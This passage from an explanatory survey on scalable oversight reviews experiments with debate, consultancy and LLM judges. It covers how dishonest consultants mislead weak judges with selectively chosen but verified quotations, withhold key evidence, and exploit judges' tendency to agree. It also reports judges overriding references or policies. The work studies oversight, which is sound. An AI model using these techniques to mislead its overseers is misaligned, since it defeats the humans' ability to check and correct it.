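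The debaters put tags around the words they quote. The program searches the story for the same run of words, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and marks the quotation as verified if it finds a match and as unverified if not. The judge is told to trust only verified quotations, although Khan and colleagues found that model judges sometimes believed unverified ones anyway. Because the words must match exactly, a faithful quotation that skips a few words in the middle is marked as unverified.

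Suppose the hidden story contains this invented passage:

> Ines locked the observatory at nine. "I am finished with this place," she told the porter, and gave him the key. On the tram she opened her notebook and saw that the last reading was wrong. She got off at the next stop and walked back up the hill in the rain. The porter was asleep, so she climbed in through the kitchen window and sat at the telescope until morning.

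The question is whether Ines gives up her work or carries on with it, and the right answer is that she carries on.

In a round of consultancy, the experimenters might assign the consultant the wrong answer, that Ines has given up. The consultant argues for it by quoting "I am finished with this place" and "gave him the key". When the judge asks what Ines did after leaving, the consultant replies that she looked back over her years there, and quotes "On the tram she opened her notebook". The program verifies all three quotations, so the judge has seen only genuine evidence, but all of it favours the wrong answer. The last quotation stops just before the words that explain why Ines turned back.

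In a round of debate, Alice argues for the wrong answer with the same quotations. Bob writes at the same time, without seeing her argument, and quotes "walked back up the hill in the rain" and "sat at the telescope until morning". The program verifies his quotations too. In the next round, Alice can say that Ines only went back to say goodbye, and Bob can quote the line about the wrong reading. The judge still has to choose between two interpretations, but it now knows about the return to the telescope.

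Verification shows that the quoted words appear in the story in this order, but not that they are representative of the story or that the conclusion follows from them. An opponent can partly make up for this. Bob has read the story and wants to win, so if he had found nothing to quote against Alice, that would have been some evidence that she was right. A consultant's failure to mention contrary evidence is much weaker evidence that the consultant is right.

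*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) includes a debate about why a family in a story is travelling together. One debater says they are missionaries, and quotes a character who looks forward to a "good-sized community" with plenty of babies. The other says they want to make money, and quotes the grandfather's boast about a hundred million dollars. Both quotations are genuine, but neither gives the reason for the journey.

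Khan and colleagues also found that judges did worse when the stronger models could argue but not quote. Judges did best when they saw quotations with no argument, because the freedom to argue helped the side with the wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues take this as a sign that verification helped the judge more than the arguments did, and they doubt that people overseeing a superhuman system would have such a tool. Khan and colleagues accept that their results apply only where debaters can supply verified evidence. Otherwise, a debater could invent a different story and the judge couldn't tell.

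### Why human judges erred

In early experiments, debates of one or two turns between people did not significantly improve human judges' accuracy on QuALITY. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported the first clear success. Its 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, took all the roles. The judge could question the experts and chose when to stop, but each extra round slightly reduced the judge's score.

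Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The researchers put the highest achievable score at about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had a faulty answer key. Debates also revealed less of the story, an average of 3.5% compared with 5.8% in consultancies. Michael and colleagues read every session that ended in a wrong verdict and recorded the causes, sometimes more than one per verdict.

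| Cause | Wrong verdicts in consultancy | Wrong verdicts in debate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | 52% | – |
| Honest expert made poor use of the evidence | 20% | 46% |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest expert | 20% | 38% |
| Dishonest expert played to the judge's false intuition | 24% | 29% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 8% | 25% |
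| Honest debater did not answer the opponent's points | 0% | 21% |

Each column covers only about 25 wrong verdicts, so the smaller differences mean little. But the most common causes of error suggest that greater skill would affect consultancy and debate differently. A more skilful consultant should be better at withholding evidence, which would make consultancy worse. A more skilful honest debater should choose better quotations, although Michael and colleagues point out that dishonest debaters would improve too.

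They also tried GPT-4 in place of the human experts. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, so debate had no detectable advantage. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new text per round as people did. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one.

### The first large test with model judges

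Khan and colleagues replaced the human experts with language models and compared model judges with human ones. The strongest debaters and consultants were GPT-4-Turbo models that wrote 16 versions of each argument and submitted the one a model rated most persuasive. The researchers limited every transcript to 900 words to stop the judge from favouring the longer text.

| Help given to the judge | Model judges | Human judges |
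|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

The judges in this experiment lacked the story but could be as capable as the debaters in other respects, so it tests an information gap and not a capability gap. A model judge that read the whole story scored 92.5%. Debate therefore closed about 60% of the distance between a blind judge and an informed one. (The unaided human score comes from a separate set of questions, so it is only roughly comparable with the other two.)

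The model judges scored 54% in consultancy, barely above chance, partly because they lacked information and partly because they tended to agree with the consultant. The consultant argued once for each answer to every question, so a judge that always agreed would score 50%. According to Arnesen and colleagues, the judge in this study agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. A judge that accepted 94% of right answers and 86% of wrong ones would score 54%. In debate, a tendency to agree does less harm because the judge cannot agree with both sides.

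Making the stronger models more persuasive made judges more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. The human judges' mistakes resembled those in the earlier study. In 74% of the wrong verdicts in consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In debate, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations in 67% of the wrong verdicts, and 26% involved an answer that was hard to demonstrate by quoting.

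Khan and colleagues found no such benefit when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. When GPT-4 was both the debaters and the judge, debate did worse than ordinary prompting on nine of ten benchmarks. GPT-4 debaters also didn't help a weaker judge, Claude 2, on general-knowledge questions. The researchers suspected that Claude 2 was not good enough at weighing arguments.

### Nine tasks, with and without a hidden article

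Kenton and colleagues tested whether these results held more widely. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each and reduced every question to two possible answers.

- In three tasks, the judge could not see the article: QuALITY, BoolQ (factual questions about Wikipedia articles) and the version of the GPQA science questions that comes with an expert's explanation.
- In five text tasks, nothing was hidden: GPQA without the explanation, the GSM8K mathematics problems, MMLU (school and college subjects), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and PrOntoQA (logic puzzles).
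- The ninth task, MMMU, has college-level questions with images, which the judge could also see.

Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and consultants. The judges, from weakest to strongest, were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 (roughly equal), and Gemini Pro 1.5. Only Gemini Pro 1.5 could handle images. Each judge also answered the questions alone. On the three tasks with articles, it did this both with and without the article.

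Every judge did best when it simply read the article. Even Gemma 7B made better use of the full text than of a stronger model's selections from it. Debate was better than consultancy on both kinds of text task and on the image questions. How it compared with a judge that answered alone, without any article, depended on the task and the judge:

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, article hidden | Debate compared with answering alone, nothing hidden |
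|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | no better | worse |
| GPT-3.5 | better | better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | better | no significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | better | worse |

The middle two rows are the most informative about weaker judges, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to use the arguments at all, and Gemini Pro 1.5 had no stronger model to learn from when nothing was hidden. On the image questions, debate did not differ significantly from answering alone (p = 0.11).

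Some of the tasks with articles test quotation better than others. BoolQ asks about facts that a model may remember from training, so the judge may not need the article. In the GPQA version, the hidden text explains the correct answer, so a debater assigned the wrong answer has to find support for it in a text written to refute it.

To find out why judges failed when nothing was hidden, Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly. In 11 of the 12 logic puzzles, the judge had made a logical mistake, often after the losing debater had identified the flaw in the other side's argument, and a true quotation would not have helped. In half of the 12 TruthfulQA cases, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater had chosen a reading that suited its answer.

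Changes to the procedure made little difference. Judges were no more accurate after three rounds than after one, or when debaters submitted the most persuasive of four drafts. Asking judges to reason in writing before they answered either had no significant effect or made them less accurate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a weak judge's own reasoning may displace the better reasoning in the transcript. Stronger debaters raised accuracy somewhat when judges could not see the article, but made little difference when they could.

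Two limits of the study could have made debate perform worse. No model was trained to debate or to judge debates, whereas models get a lot of practice answering questions directly. The debaters had also been through training that encourages honesty, which may have made them worse at defending wrong answers.

### When the stronger model chooses its answer

In ordinary use, the danger is that a model reaches a wrong answer on its own, without being assigned it, and persuades the judge of it. Kenton and colleagues studied this with open consultancy and a matching form of debate, in which one debater defends the answer it chooses and its opponent must defend the other.

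They reused existing conversations for this. They asked Gemini Pro 1.5 each question directly, then kept only the consultancies in which it had been assigned the answer it gave. In the debates, they treated the debater arguing for that answer as the one that had chosen its side.

The judge agreed with the consultant about equally often whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. Its verdicts were therefore almost useless for identifying the consultant's mistakes. Its overall accuracy could still look good because the consultant was usually right. If developers trained the consultant on those verdicts, they would reward its wrong answers at about the same rate as its right ones.

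The judge accepted the model's chosen answer less often when an opponent argued against it. The judge did somewhat worse when that answer was right and much better when it was wrong. The model usually chose correctly, so adding an opponent did not improve accuracy overall. On the tasks with hidden articles, open consultancy was more accurate than open debate. On the other tasks, the two were about equal for the strongest judge, and weaker judges did better with consultancy. The better method depends on how harmful a false acceptance is compared with a false rejection.

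These results correct those in the first version. After a comment from the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger, Kenton and colleagues looked for bugs and revised the plots in July 2024. The main change was a higher reported accuracy for open consultancy.

### Whether consultancy is too easy to beat

Debate beat assigned consultancy in most of these experiments, though not when GPT-4 replaced the experts in Michael and colleagues' study. But assigned consultancy may be a poor baseline, because the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues chose the even split to give the judge the same starting odds as in a debate, and to imitate the worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the people whose ratings steer a model's training cannot tell true answers from false ones. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained this way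 may well be right more than half the time.

In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) argued that researchers should compare debate with a consultant that picks its own side. Roger proposed training the consultant to be as convincing as possible, then accepting whichever answer it picks. If the consultant can accurately compare the best arguments for each answer, it will pick the right answer whenever the argument for that answer is more convincing, even if it is trained only to be convincing. An assigned consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time, and the judge never hears the better argument for comparison.

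Roger also argued that open consultancy could sometimes beat debate. Suppose true arguments are slightly more convincing on average, but the judge's reactions are noisy. The true argument's convincingness, c₁, is normally distributed around ε, and the false argument's, c₂, around −ε, each with standard deviation σ. In debate, a judge that compares the two arguments picks the right one with probability Φ(√2·ε/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If σ is ten times ε, this probability is only about 56%. In open consultancy, a consultant that knows the averages but cannot predict the noise does best by always arguing for the truth.

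This model assumes that an argument is just as convincing alone as it is beside its rival, which Roger calls somewhat unrealistic. One commenter on the post objected that the purpose of debate is to let the judge compare the two. A proof that √3 is rational and a proof that it is irrational could each seem plausible to a non-expert, who would discover the problem only by seeing both. If a false argument can be as convincing as a true one, a dishonest consultant that picks its own side can mislead the judge on every such question. Another commenter noted that judges may stop paying attention once a consultant is usually right.

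Kenton and colleagues' open test does not settle the dispute, because they did not train the consultant to be convincing and they counted the judge's verdict as the final answer. Arnesen and colleagues still assigned the answers to be argued, but made consultancy a stronger competitor. They first trained the judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, on human verdicts, because the untrained model agreed with consultants 72% of the time. They then had it judge a small Llama model's arguments on 433 QuALITY questions.

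| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, assigned the right answer half the time | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately, with the scores averaged | 72% |
| The same two consultants together in one text | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

The objection was therefore largely right about the size of debate's advantage. Seven of the nine points between the first and last rows came from letting the judge consider both answers, without either consultant replying to the other. The judge was also as accurate after one-turn debates, which leave no room for rebuttal, as after two-turn debates. Irving and colleagues had expected debate to work because debaters would expose each other's false claims, but in this experiment the judge gained little or nothing from rebuttals.

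Training gave debate a further advantage. Judges became 4 percentage points more accurate as the debaters learned to win, but no more accurate as the consultants did. After training, the debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story. The consultants seem to have quoted less, and almost all the quotations in their second speeches repeated ones from the first. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that unsupported claims stand out when the other side has evidence. But their consultants never chose an answer, so Roger's prediction that a trained open consultant would beat debate on QuALITY remained untested.

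More recent work supports the finding that a judge does best when it has the source. In Kumar and colleagues' 2026 tests, a mid-tier judge with the source did better than a more capable judge without it. The evidence on debate is less consistent. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a benefit for weak judges, while *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) finds that debate leads people to correct their mistakes but does not do the same for model judges.

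In all the quotation experiments, the stronger model chooses which parts of the source the judge will see. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, propose that the reviewer choose what to check instead. For example, a model might claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. If the schedule has to meet J requirements and the reviewer checks one at random against fixed records, a faulty schedule fails with probability at least 1/J, whatever the model says in its defence. A verified quotation offers no such guarantee, because a dishonest model can choose one that will pass. But random checks work only when the reviewer can test parts of a claim separately, which is often impossible for a claim about why a character in a story went home.

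## When the judge's own knowledge overrides the source

The judges in the QuALITY experiments probably had no prior knowledge of the stories. In most other settings, a judge has prior knowledge about the subject of a claim, and the source sometimes contradicts it. This is called a knowledge conflict, and the judge has to follow one or the other. A short reference answer is the cleanest way to study these conflicts, because a wrong verdict is then unlikely to come from misreading.

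### The swapped-reference test

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced the reference answer to a question with a different one and told the judge to grade by whatever reference it received. One question asks who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 football World Cup, and the original reference is Gianluigi Buffon. A random swap replaces the reference with another answer of the same type from the same dataset, here Joyce John II, who was not a footballer. A plausible swap uses a believable wrong answer from GPT-5, here another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann. The researchers kept only replacements that the judges considered wrong, so that every swapped reference conflicted with the judges' own knowledge.

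Each question also has two candidate answers, written as full sentences. One agrees with the original reference and the other with the replacement. Two references and two candidates make four pairings, each with a definite right verdict:

| Reference given to the judge | Candidate says Buffon | Candidate says Lehmann |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon (original) | correct | incorrect |
| Lehmann (swapped) | incorrect | correct |

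Accuracy is calculated separately for each reference. For N questions, with *a* standing for the reference (original or swapped) and *b* for the candidate,

ACCᵃ = (1 / 2N) × Σᵢ Σ_b 1[verdict on question *i* with *a* and *b* is right]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The right verdict is "correct" when *a* and *b* match and "incorrect" when they don't. Since half the candidates match, this is also the judge's balanced accuracy. The reference-polarity accuracy gap is the accuracy with the original reference minus the accuracy with the swapped one. A gap near zero is a good sign only if both accuracies are high, because a judge that passed every candidate would score 50% with either reference and have no gap.

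Lee and colleagues tested 13 judges on four sets of questions: NQ-Open (general knowledge), PopQA (facts about people and things of varying fame), SciQ (science) and FreshQA (facts that change at different speeds). The losses were largest on SciQ with random swaps. The last two columns of the table show the two halves of the swapped-reference accuracy separately.

| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, swapped reference | Matching candidates passed, swapped reference | Non-matching candidates failed, swapped reference |
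|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 14.7% | 83.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 30.3% | 42.1% |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | 98.3% | 58.3% | 92.7% | 24.0% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 94.4% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 91.8% |

(The two halves for the larger reasoning model average 84.5%, slightly below the accuracy that Lee and colleagues report for it.)

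### What a score of 50% means

Under a swapped reference, a judge that rejects every candidate scores 50%, because half the candidates don't match the reference. A judge that ignores the reference and grades by its own knowledge scores close to 0%. For example, when the reference answer is changed from Buffon to Lehmann, this judge still passes Buffon and fails Lehmann, getting both wrong.

GPT-4o behaved like the judge that rejects everything, passing 14.0% of the candidates that matched the swapped reference and 14.5% of those that didn't. Its verdicts therefore gave almost no information about whether a candidate matched. One possible explanation is that GPT-4o required a candidate to agree with both the reference and its own knowledge. The right candidate agrees with both when the reference is the original, but no candidate can when the reference is swapped. Qwen-3-30B showed nearly the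 same pattern.

Llama-3.3-70B scored lower than it would have by rejecting every candidate. It passed 58% of the candidates that repeated the original answer but only 30% of those that matched the reference, which is closer to grading from its own knowledge. The small reasoning model made the opposite mistake to GPT-4o's. It passed nearly all the candidates that matched the reference but also 76% of those that didn't, as though agreement with either the reference or its own knowledge were enough.

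Judges with similar accuracy can therefore make very different errors. A judge like GPT-4o rejects correct claims that contradict its own knowledge. This is a problem for oversight, because a stronger model is useful partly for knowledge the judge lacks. A judge like the small Qwen model wrongly accepts claims that match its own knowledge, even when the reference has changed.

Plausible swaps did much less damage. GPT-4o still lost between 8.4 and 22.0 points, depending on the dataset, but most of the other judges lost less than 6 points outside SciQ.

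### Whether larger or newer judges do better

Lee and colleagues conclude that using larger judges does not solve the problem, which they call a fundamental limitation of current judges. Their results support the point about size for models that answer without long reasoning. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the SciQ gap under random swaps grew from 42.3 points at 7 billion parameters to 49.3 at 32 billion and 57.6 at 72 billion. In the Llama-3.1 family, it shrank a little, from 48.0 points at 8 billion to 41.1 at 70 billion.

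The stronger conclusion is hard to reconcile with the results for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The table gives the gap in percentage points under random swaps.

| Judge | NQ-Open | SciQ | PopQA | FreshQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 23.7 | 44.3 | 11.9 | 23.2 |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | 14.6 | 40.0 | 3.4 | 10.5 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 28.9 | 49.3 | 13.0 | 28.4 |
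| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 7.2 | 13.8 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 2.4 |

The reasoning version had a smaller gap in every case. Size also mattered among the reasoning models, as the larger Qwen model lost 13.8 points on SciQ and the smaller one lost 40.0. The two 30-billion-parameter models come closest to a controlled comparison, but their training also differs, so longer reasoning may not be the only cause. GPT-5 was the newest judge in the study, and developers have released much stronger models since. The test suggests that the remaining error is small for judges of that class, but it may be large for the cheap, fast models that people often use as judges.

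### Why judges ignore the reference

If judges couldn't follow the grading instructions, they would also fail when the swapped reference matched their own answers. Lee and colleagues tested this by asking each judge the questions directly and, where its answer differed from the original reference, using that answer as the swapped reference. The gap on NQ-Open almost disappeared, which suggests that the earlier failures came from the conflict between the reference and the judge's own knowledge, not from trouble with the task.

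The result also limits that explanation. In this version of the test, the original reference is the one that contradicts the judge. If judges overrode every reference that contradicted them, they would have done worse with the original reference than with their own answer, but they did about equally well with both. The judges had answered these questions wrongly, so their beliefs may have been weak, and the original references were real answers that would have looked reasonable. Judges seem to override a reference mainly when they are confident or when the reference looks absurd.

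Two other comparisons fit this. When Lee and colleagues swapped in either very famous or obscure people, as measured by Wikipedia page views, the gap was larger with famous people for every judge shown. A judge has enough information about Dwayne Johnson to reject the claim that he played the Elephant Man, but it may have none about an obscure person. On FreshQA, the gap was small for facts that change quickly and larger for facts that never change, which probably appeared in the judge's training data many times in the same form.

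The effect of the judge's confidence is hard to separate from the effect of absurd replacement answers in these data. SciQ asks about stable scientific facts, but its answers are often ordinary terms, so a random replacement can turn a sentence into nonsense. PopQA had the smallest gaps, and it mostly asks "who" questions, where a sentence can still make sense after one name replaces another.

When judges know little about a subject, the effect is weak. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had nine models write sentences from small sets of data about Czech and Slovak subjects. Some of the data sets were accurate and others were deliberately false. Judges then scored each text from 1 to 5 for how faithful it was to its data. Kimi K3 scored texts based on false data only 0.049 points lower than texts based on accurate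 data. When DeepSeek V4 Pro judged the same texts, the difference was 0.177.

Part of any such difference could come from the writers. To isolate the judge's contribution, Kochelka and colleagues compared Kimi's scores with human scores for 648 texts. Kimi scored texts 0.35 points higher than people did when the data were accurate, but only 0.16 points higher when the data were false. So even this judge favoured true statements by about 0.2 points when it was supposed to score faithfulness alone. The subjects were obscure enough that neither judge could reliably tell which data were false, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when a source contradicts a judge's firm beliefs.

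### What prompting can fix

Lee and colleagues tried four changes to GPT-4o's prompt. In the "direct" prompt, they warned the judge that the reference might differ from its own knowledge and told it to use only the reference. In the second, they gave worked examples of grading by swapped references. In the third, they asked for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict, and in the fourth, they took a majority vote over several such answers. Each cell gives the gap for random swaps, then for plausible swaps.

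| Dataset | Standard prompt | Direct instruction | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Reasoning with a majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 37.3 / 13.0 | 22.5 / 11.2 | 33.3 / 15.6 | 40.3 / 8.1 | 42.7 / 7.1 |
| SciQ | 48.7 / 22.0 | 34.1 / 20.2 | 49.2 / 26.6 | 66.2 / 17.8 | 65.4 / 11.8 |
| PopQA | 27.1 / 10.9 | 18.5 / 10.4 | 25.9 / 12.4 | 15.7 / 2.3 | 16.7 / 2.0 |
| FreshQA | 32.8 / 8.4 | 21.5 / 7.4 | 28.4 / 9.2 | 35.0 / 2.1 | 39.6 / 1.9 |

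The direct instruction was the only change that reduced the gap in all eight tests, but never came close to removing it. The worked examples made results on plausible swaps slightly worse, even though they showed the behaviour the researchers wanted.

Step-by-step reasoning helped with every plausible swap and hurt with random swaps on three of the four datasets. With step-by-step reasoning on SciQ, accuracy was 66.2 points lower with the swapped reference than with the original. Accuracy with the swapped reference was therefore at most 33.8%, well below the score for rejecting everything.

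To find out why, Lee and colleagues read 50 cases with random swaps that GPT-4o had judged correctly under the standard prompt but incorrectly when it reasoned. In all 50, GPT-4o overruled the reference in its written reasoning. One question asks for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, with the reference changed from Shere Khan to Bing Russell. The candidate's answer was Bing Russell. GPT-4o wrote that the reference was incorrect, that the candidate repeated the error and that the answer should be Shere Khan, and then marked the candidate's answer wrong.

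Writing out the steps let the judge check the reference as well as the candidate. An absurd reference fails that check. If the reference is plausible, it may pass, or the judge may never think to check it, and the judge then uses the extra steps for its actual task of comparing the two answers. This account of plausible references is a guess, because the 50 cases include no plausible swaps and no cases in which reasoning helped. The PopQA results are consistent with it, since reasoning reduced the gap there even for random swaps, and random names are less absurd in that dataset.

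Asking GPT-4o to reason did not make it as robust as the reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B, so the robustness of reasoning models probably comes from their training as well as from the extra text they generate.

### Tasks that need the source, memory or both

Following the source more closely is not always an improvement. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, gave models the same conflicting passages with different instructions. They first identified what each model consistently believed, then gave it a passage that agreed with the belief, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it implausibly. For example, if a model believed that a boulder made the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, the plausible alternative was Mars's gravity and the implausible one was a dance party.

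In one task, GPT-5.2 had to answer only from the passage. It scored about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with passages it agreed with. In a second task, it had to ignore the passage and answer from memory. It scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with its memory, 33.7% when the passage was a plausible contradiction, and 71.8% when it was an implausible one. In both tasks, then, GPT-5.2 sometimes relied on the source it was supposed to ignore. Conflict between passage and memory made little difference when the task was only to copy out the relevant sentence.

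Other tasks required both sources of knowledge. In one, the model received a passage that supported its belief and another that contradicted it, and had to report both answers. GPT-5.2 was no more likely to report both when the contradiction was plausible. Its F1 score was 59.7% with a plausible contradiction and 66.6% with an implausible one.

Remedies that make a model rely more on the source are risky to apply everywhere, because they can lower accuracy when the model should answer from memory. When a plausible passage contradicted what the model remembered, adding an explanation to the passage raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy from 70.2% to 85.5% on a task that required using the passage. The same addition lowered its accuracy from 25.7% to 4.1% on a task that required using memory. Repeating the passage instead of explaining it also increased reliance on it, but hurt accuracy less on the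 memory task.

These models were answering questions, which is a different task from judging. Sun, Bai and Dredze ran a small study of GPT-4o as a judge, using 50 answers that two people also graded. They measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. κ was 0.90 between the two people and averaged 0.79 between GPT-4o and a person. With 50 examples, neither figure is precise.

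In one disagreement, the question was whether you can treat a toothache at home without a dentist, and the reference answer was "yes". The passage recommended remedies such as motor oil and sandpaper, and the answer under review repeated them. GPT-4o failed the answer because the advice was wrong and dangerous. Its prompt had told it not to check facts, to assume the reference was correct, and to allow false details if the main answer was right. The verdict is an error under those rules, although few people would want a judge to let that answer reach a patient.

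Sun and colleagues suggest that the problem may be worse when the judge is a stronger model, because GPT-5.2 did badly on their memory task. They did not test GPT-5.2 as a judge, and GPT-5's small losses in the swapped-reference test are evidence against this. But matching a sentence to a short reference answer is much easier than answering from an implausible passage, so GPT-5's result may not apply to judges that have to interpret a source.

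### When the source should prevail

Suppose a survey of a county's drinking water reports fourteen wells above the nitrate limit, and the judge remembers eleven from an older report. If the claim is "the survey reports fourteen wells", the survey determines whether it is correct, and the judge's memory is irrelevant. If the claim is "fourteen wells in the county exceed the limit", the survey is only evidence and could contain a misprint. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same distinction formally: a response can follow from the evidence and be false, or be true without support from it.

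Lee and colleagues' test belongs to the first kind, because the instructions make the reference the standard. They acknowledge that some of their references look implausible, but argue that a judge in this role has to follow its instructions anyway. The argument is sound for an exam with a fixed answer key, or for a fact that changed after the judge's training ended. But following the reference would be a poor rule for a fact-checker whose search has returned a false document.

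Verifiers, judges that check claims against retrieved evidence, can reject accurate evidence because of a wrong belief or accept false evidence over a correct one. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) first asked seven models to judge each claim several times without evidence. They counted a model as confident if it gave the same verdict every time. If the verdict was right, they supplied evidence that GPT-4o had altered to be false. If it was wrong, they supplied accurate evidence.

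DeepSeek-V3 kept 72% of its confident, correct verdicts when shown false evidence, and accurate evidence corrected 41% of its confident, wrong ones. The figures were 40% and 25% for GPT-4o-mini, and 30% and 31% for Llama 3 8B, so these two models abandoned most of their confident, correct verdicts but kept most of their confident, wrong ones. When DeepSeek-V3 was wrong but unsure, accurate evidence corrected it 67% of the time, consistent with the finding that weak beliefs change more easily. These are older models, and larger ones in the same family did better.

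An incomplete reference can also mislead a judge. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examined 26 answers that were wrong according to a dataset's reference answers but that human annotators found factually correct. Judges given only the references scored these answers 0.29 to 0.34 on average, while judges given retrieved facts scored them 0.65 to 0.78. Across 624 answers, a judge that relied on the references wrongly passed 5 and wrongly failed 66. A match with the reference was therefore good evidence that an answer was correct, but a mismatch was much weaker evidence that it was wrong. The paper recommends trusting a match and looking for independent facts when the references are inconclusive.

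No general instruction about which source to trust can handle all these cases. In their direct prompt, Lee and colleagues forbid the judge to use outside knowledge. *FutureBench* (2026) includes a prompt for a question-answering model with the opposite rule, that context which contradicts what the model knows is probably wrong. Each rule is right for some tasks and harmful for others, so whoever designs the check has to decide whether the judge should treat the source as the standard for correctness or only as evidence.

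The designer could also ask for two verdicts, one on whether the claim agrees with the source and one on whether the source is credible, though a judge might not use the second much. When Shah and colleagues let judges report a conflict between an incomplete record and the documents, only one of the four judges did so for more than a few errors.

### Remedies tested on judges

A safety policy is a clear example of a source that defines correctness, because a company can decide what its system should block. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges altered policies. One policy classified any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another classified every mention of a sensitive topic as unsafe, even a request for support services. On a set of prompts in four languages, the judges changed about 5% of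 their verdicts when the new policies required them to change more than 15%. With the ordinary policy, they were about as accurate as with no policy, so a standard test would not have revealed that they were ignoring it.

The researchers then removed the idea of safety from the task by renaming the same categories class 1 and class 2 and asking the judges to sort the prompts. The judges changed their verdicts in response to the altered policies more than twice as often as before, and their accuracy rose, although they still did not comply fully. This suggests that they had understood the policies and that the words "safe" and "unsafe" led them to apply a boundary learned in training. Another test used a policy that defined only ball sports as unsafe. Most judges applied it almost perfectly, but a few still flagged material that was dangerous in the ordinary sense.

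Neutral labels are an easy remedy, but they work by weakening the prior knowledge that also protects the judge from bad instructions. Alloula and colleagues warn that a more adaptable judge is also more vulnerable to incorrect information. Neutral labels would be harder to apply to Lee and colleagues' questions, since neutral class names do not hide the fact that Buffon won the award.

Telling the judge about the conflict was less successful. When Kochelka and colleagues disclosed whether the data were accurate, false or fictional, DeepSeek's scores rose by 0.148 points on average and by 0.25 points for texts based on false data, but its agreement with human scores fell from 0.592 to 0.499 on weighted κ. Kimi's scores rose by only 0.050 points, which they attribute to ordinary variation between runs.

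Training can make a judge depend more on its evidence. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) first asked judges to give a verdict and cite the sentences that supported it. They then deleted those sentences and asked again, for several rounds. A judge that relies on the evidence should switch to "not enough information", but untrained judges often kept their verdict and cited an irrelevant sentence. For example, after the sentence stating that Queen is a British band formed in London was deleted, a judge might still call that claim supported.

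Their training method, REAL, uses each claim twice, once with all the sentences S and once without the set of supporting or refuting sentences E. It minimises

−log P(right verdict, E | claim, S) − log P("not enough information", no citation | claim, S without E)

The first term rewards the right verdict with the right citation. The second penalises the judge for keeping its verdict after the evidence is removed. Annotators often mark only some of the sentences that would be enough to support a verdict, so Deng and colleagues had three other models look for more and removed those that a majority identified. Without that step, the training could penalise a judge for using evidence that was still in the text. On four fact-checking datasets, the trained judges depended more on the evidence than judges trained the standard way.

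REAL trains a judge to stop when evidence is missing, which is a different skill from following evidence that contradicts its beliefs. Sun, Shang and colleagues address contradiction more directly. Their method leaves the model unchanged and adjusts how it weighs its prior verdict against the evidence when it judges a claim. It was the best or close to the best in five of six model families. Lee and colleagues propose training judges on examples where the right verdict requires setting aside what they know, but they did not test the idea.

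## Judging a question the judge could not answer

In the tests of knowledge conflict, the judge had a reference answer or a passage to use. Often a judge has neither and must rely on the question, the claim and its prior knowledge. The simplest procedure is then for the judge to work out its own answer and pass the claim if it matches.

### Which errors to expect

If a judge did exactly this, its errors would depend on whether its own answer was right.

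| | Claim is right | Claim is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's own answer is right | Answers agree: correct acceptance | Answers differ: correct rejection |
| Judge's own answer is wrong | Answers differ: false rejection | Same mistake: false acceptance. Different mistakes: correct rejection |

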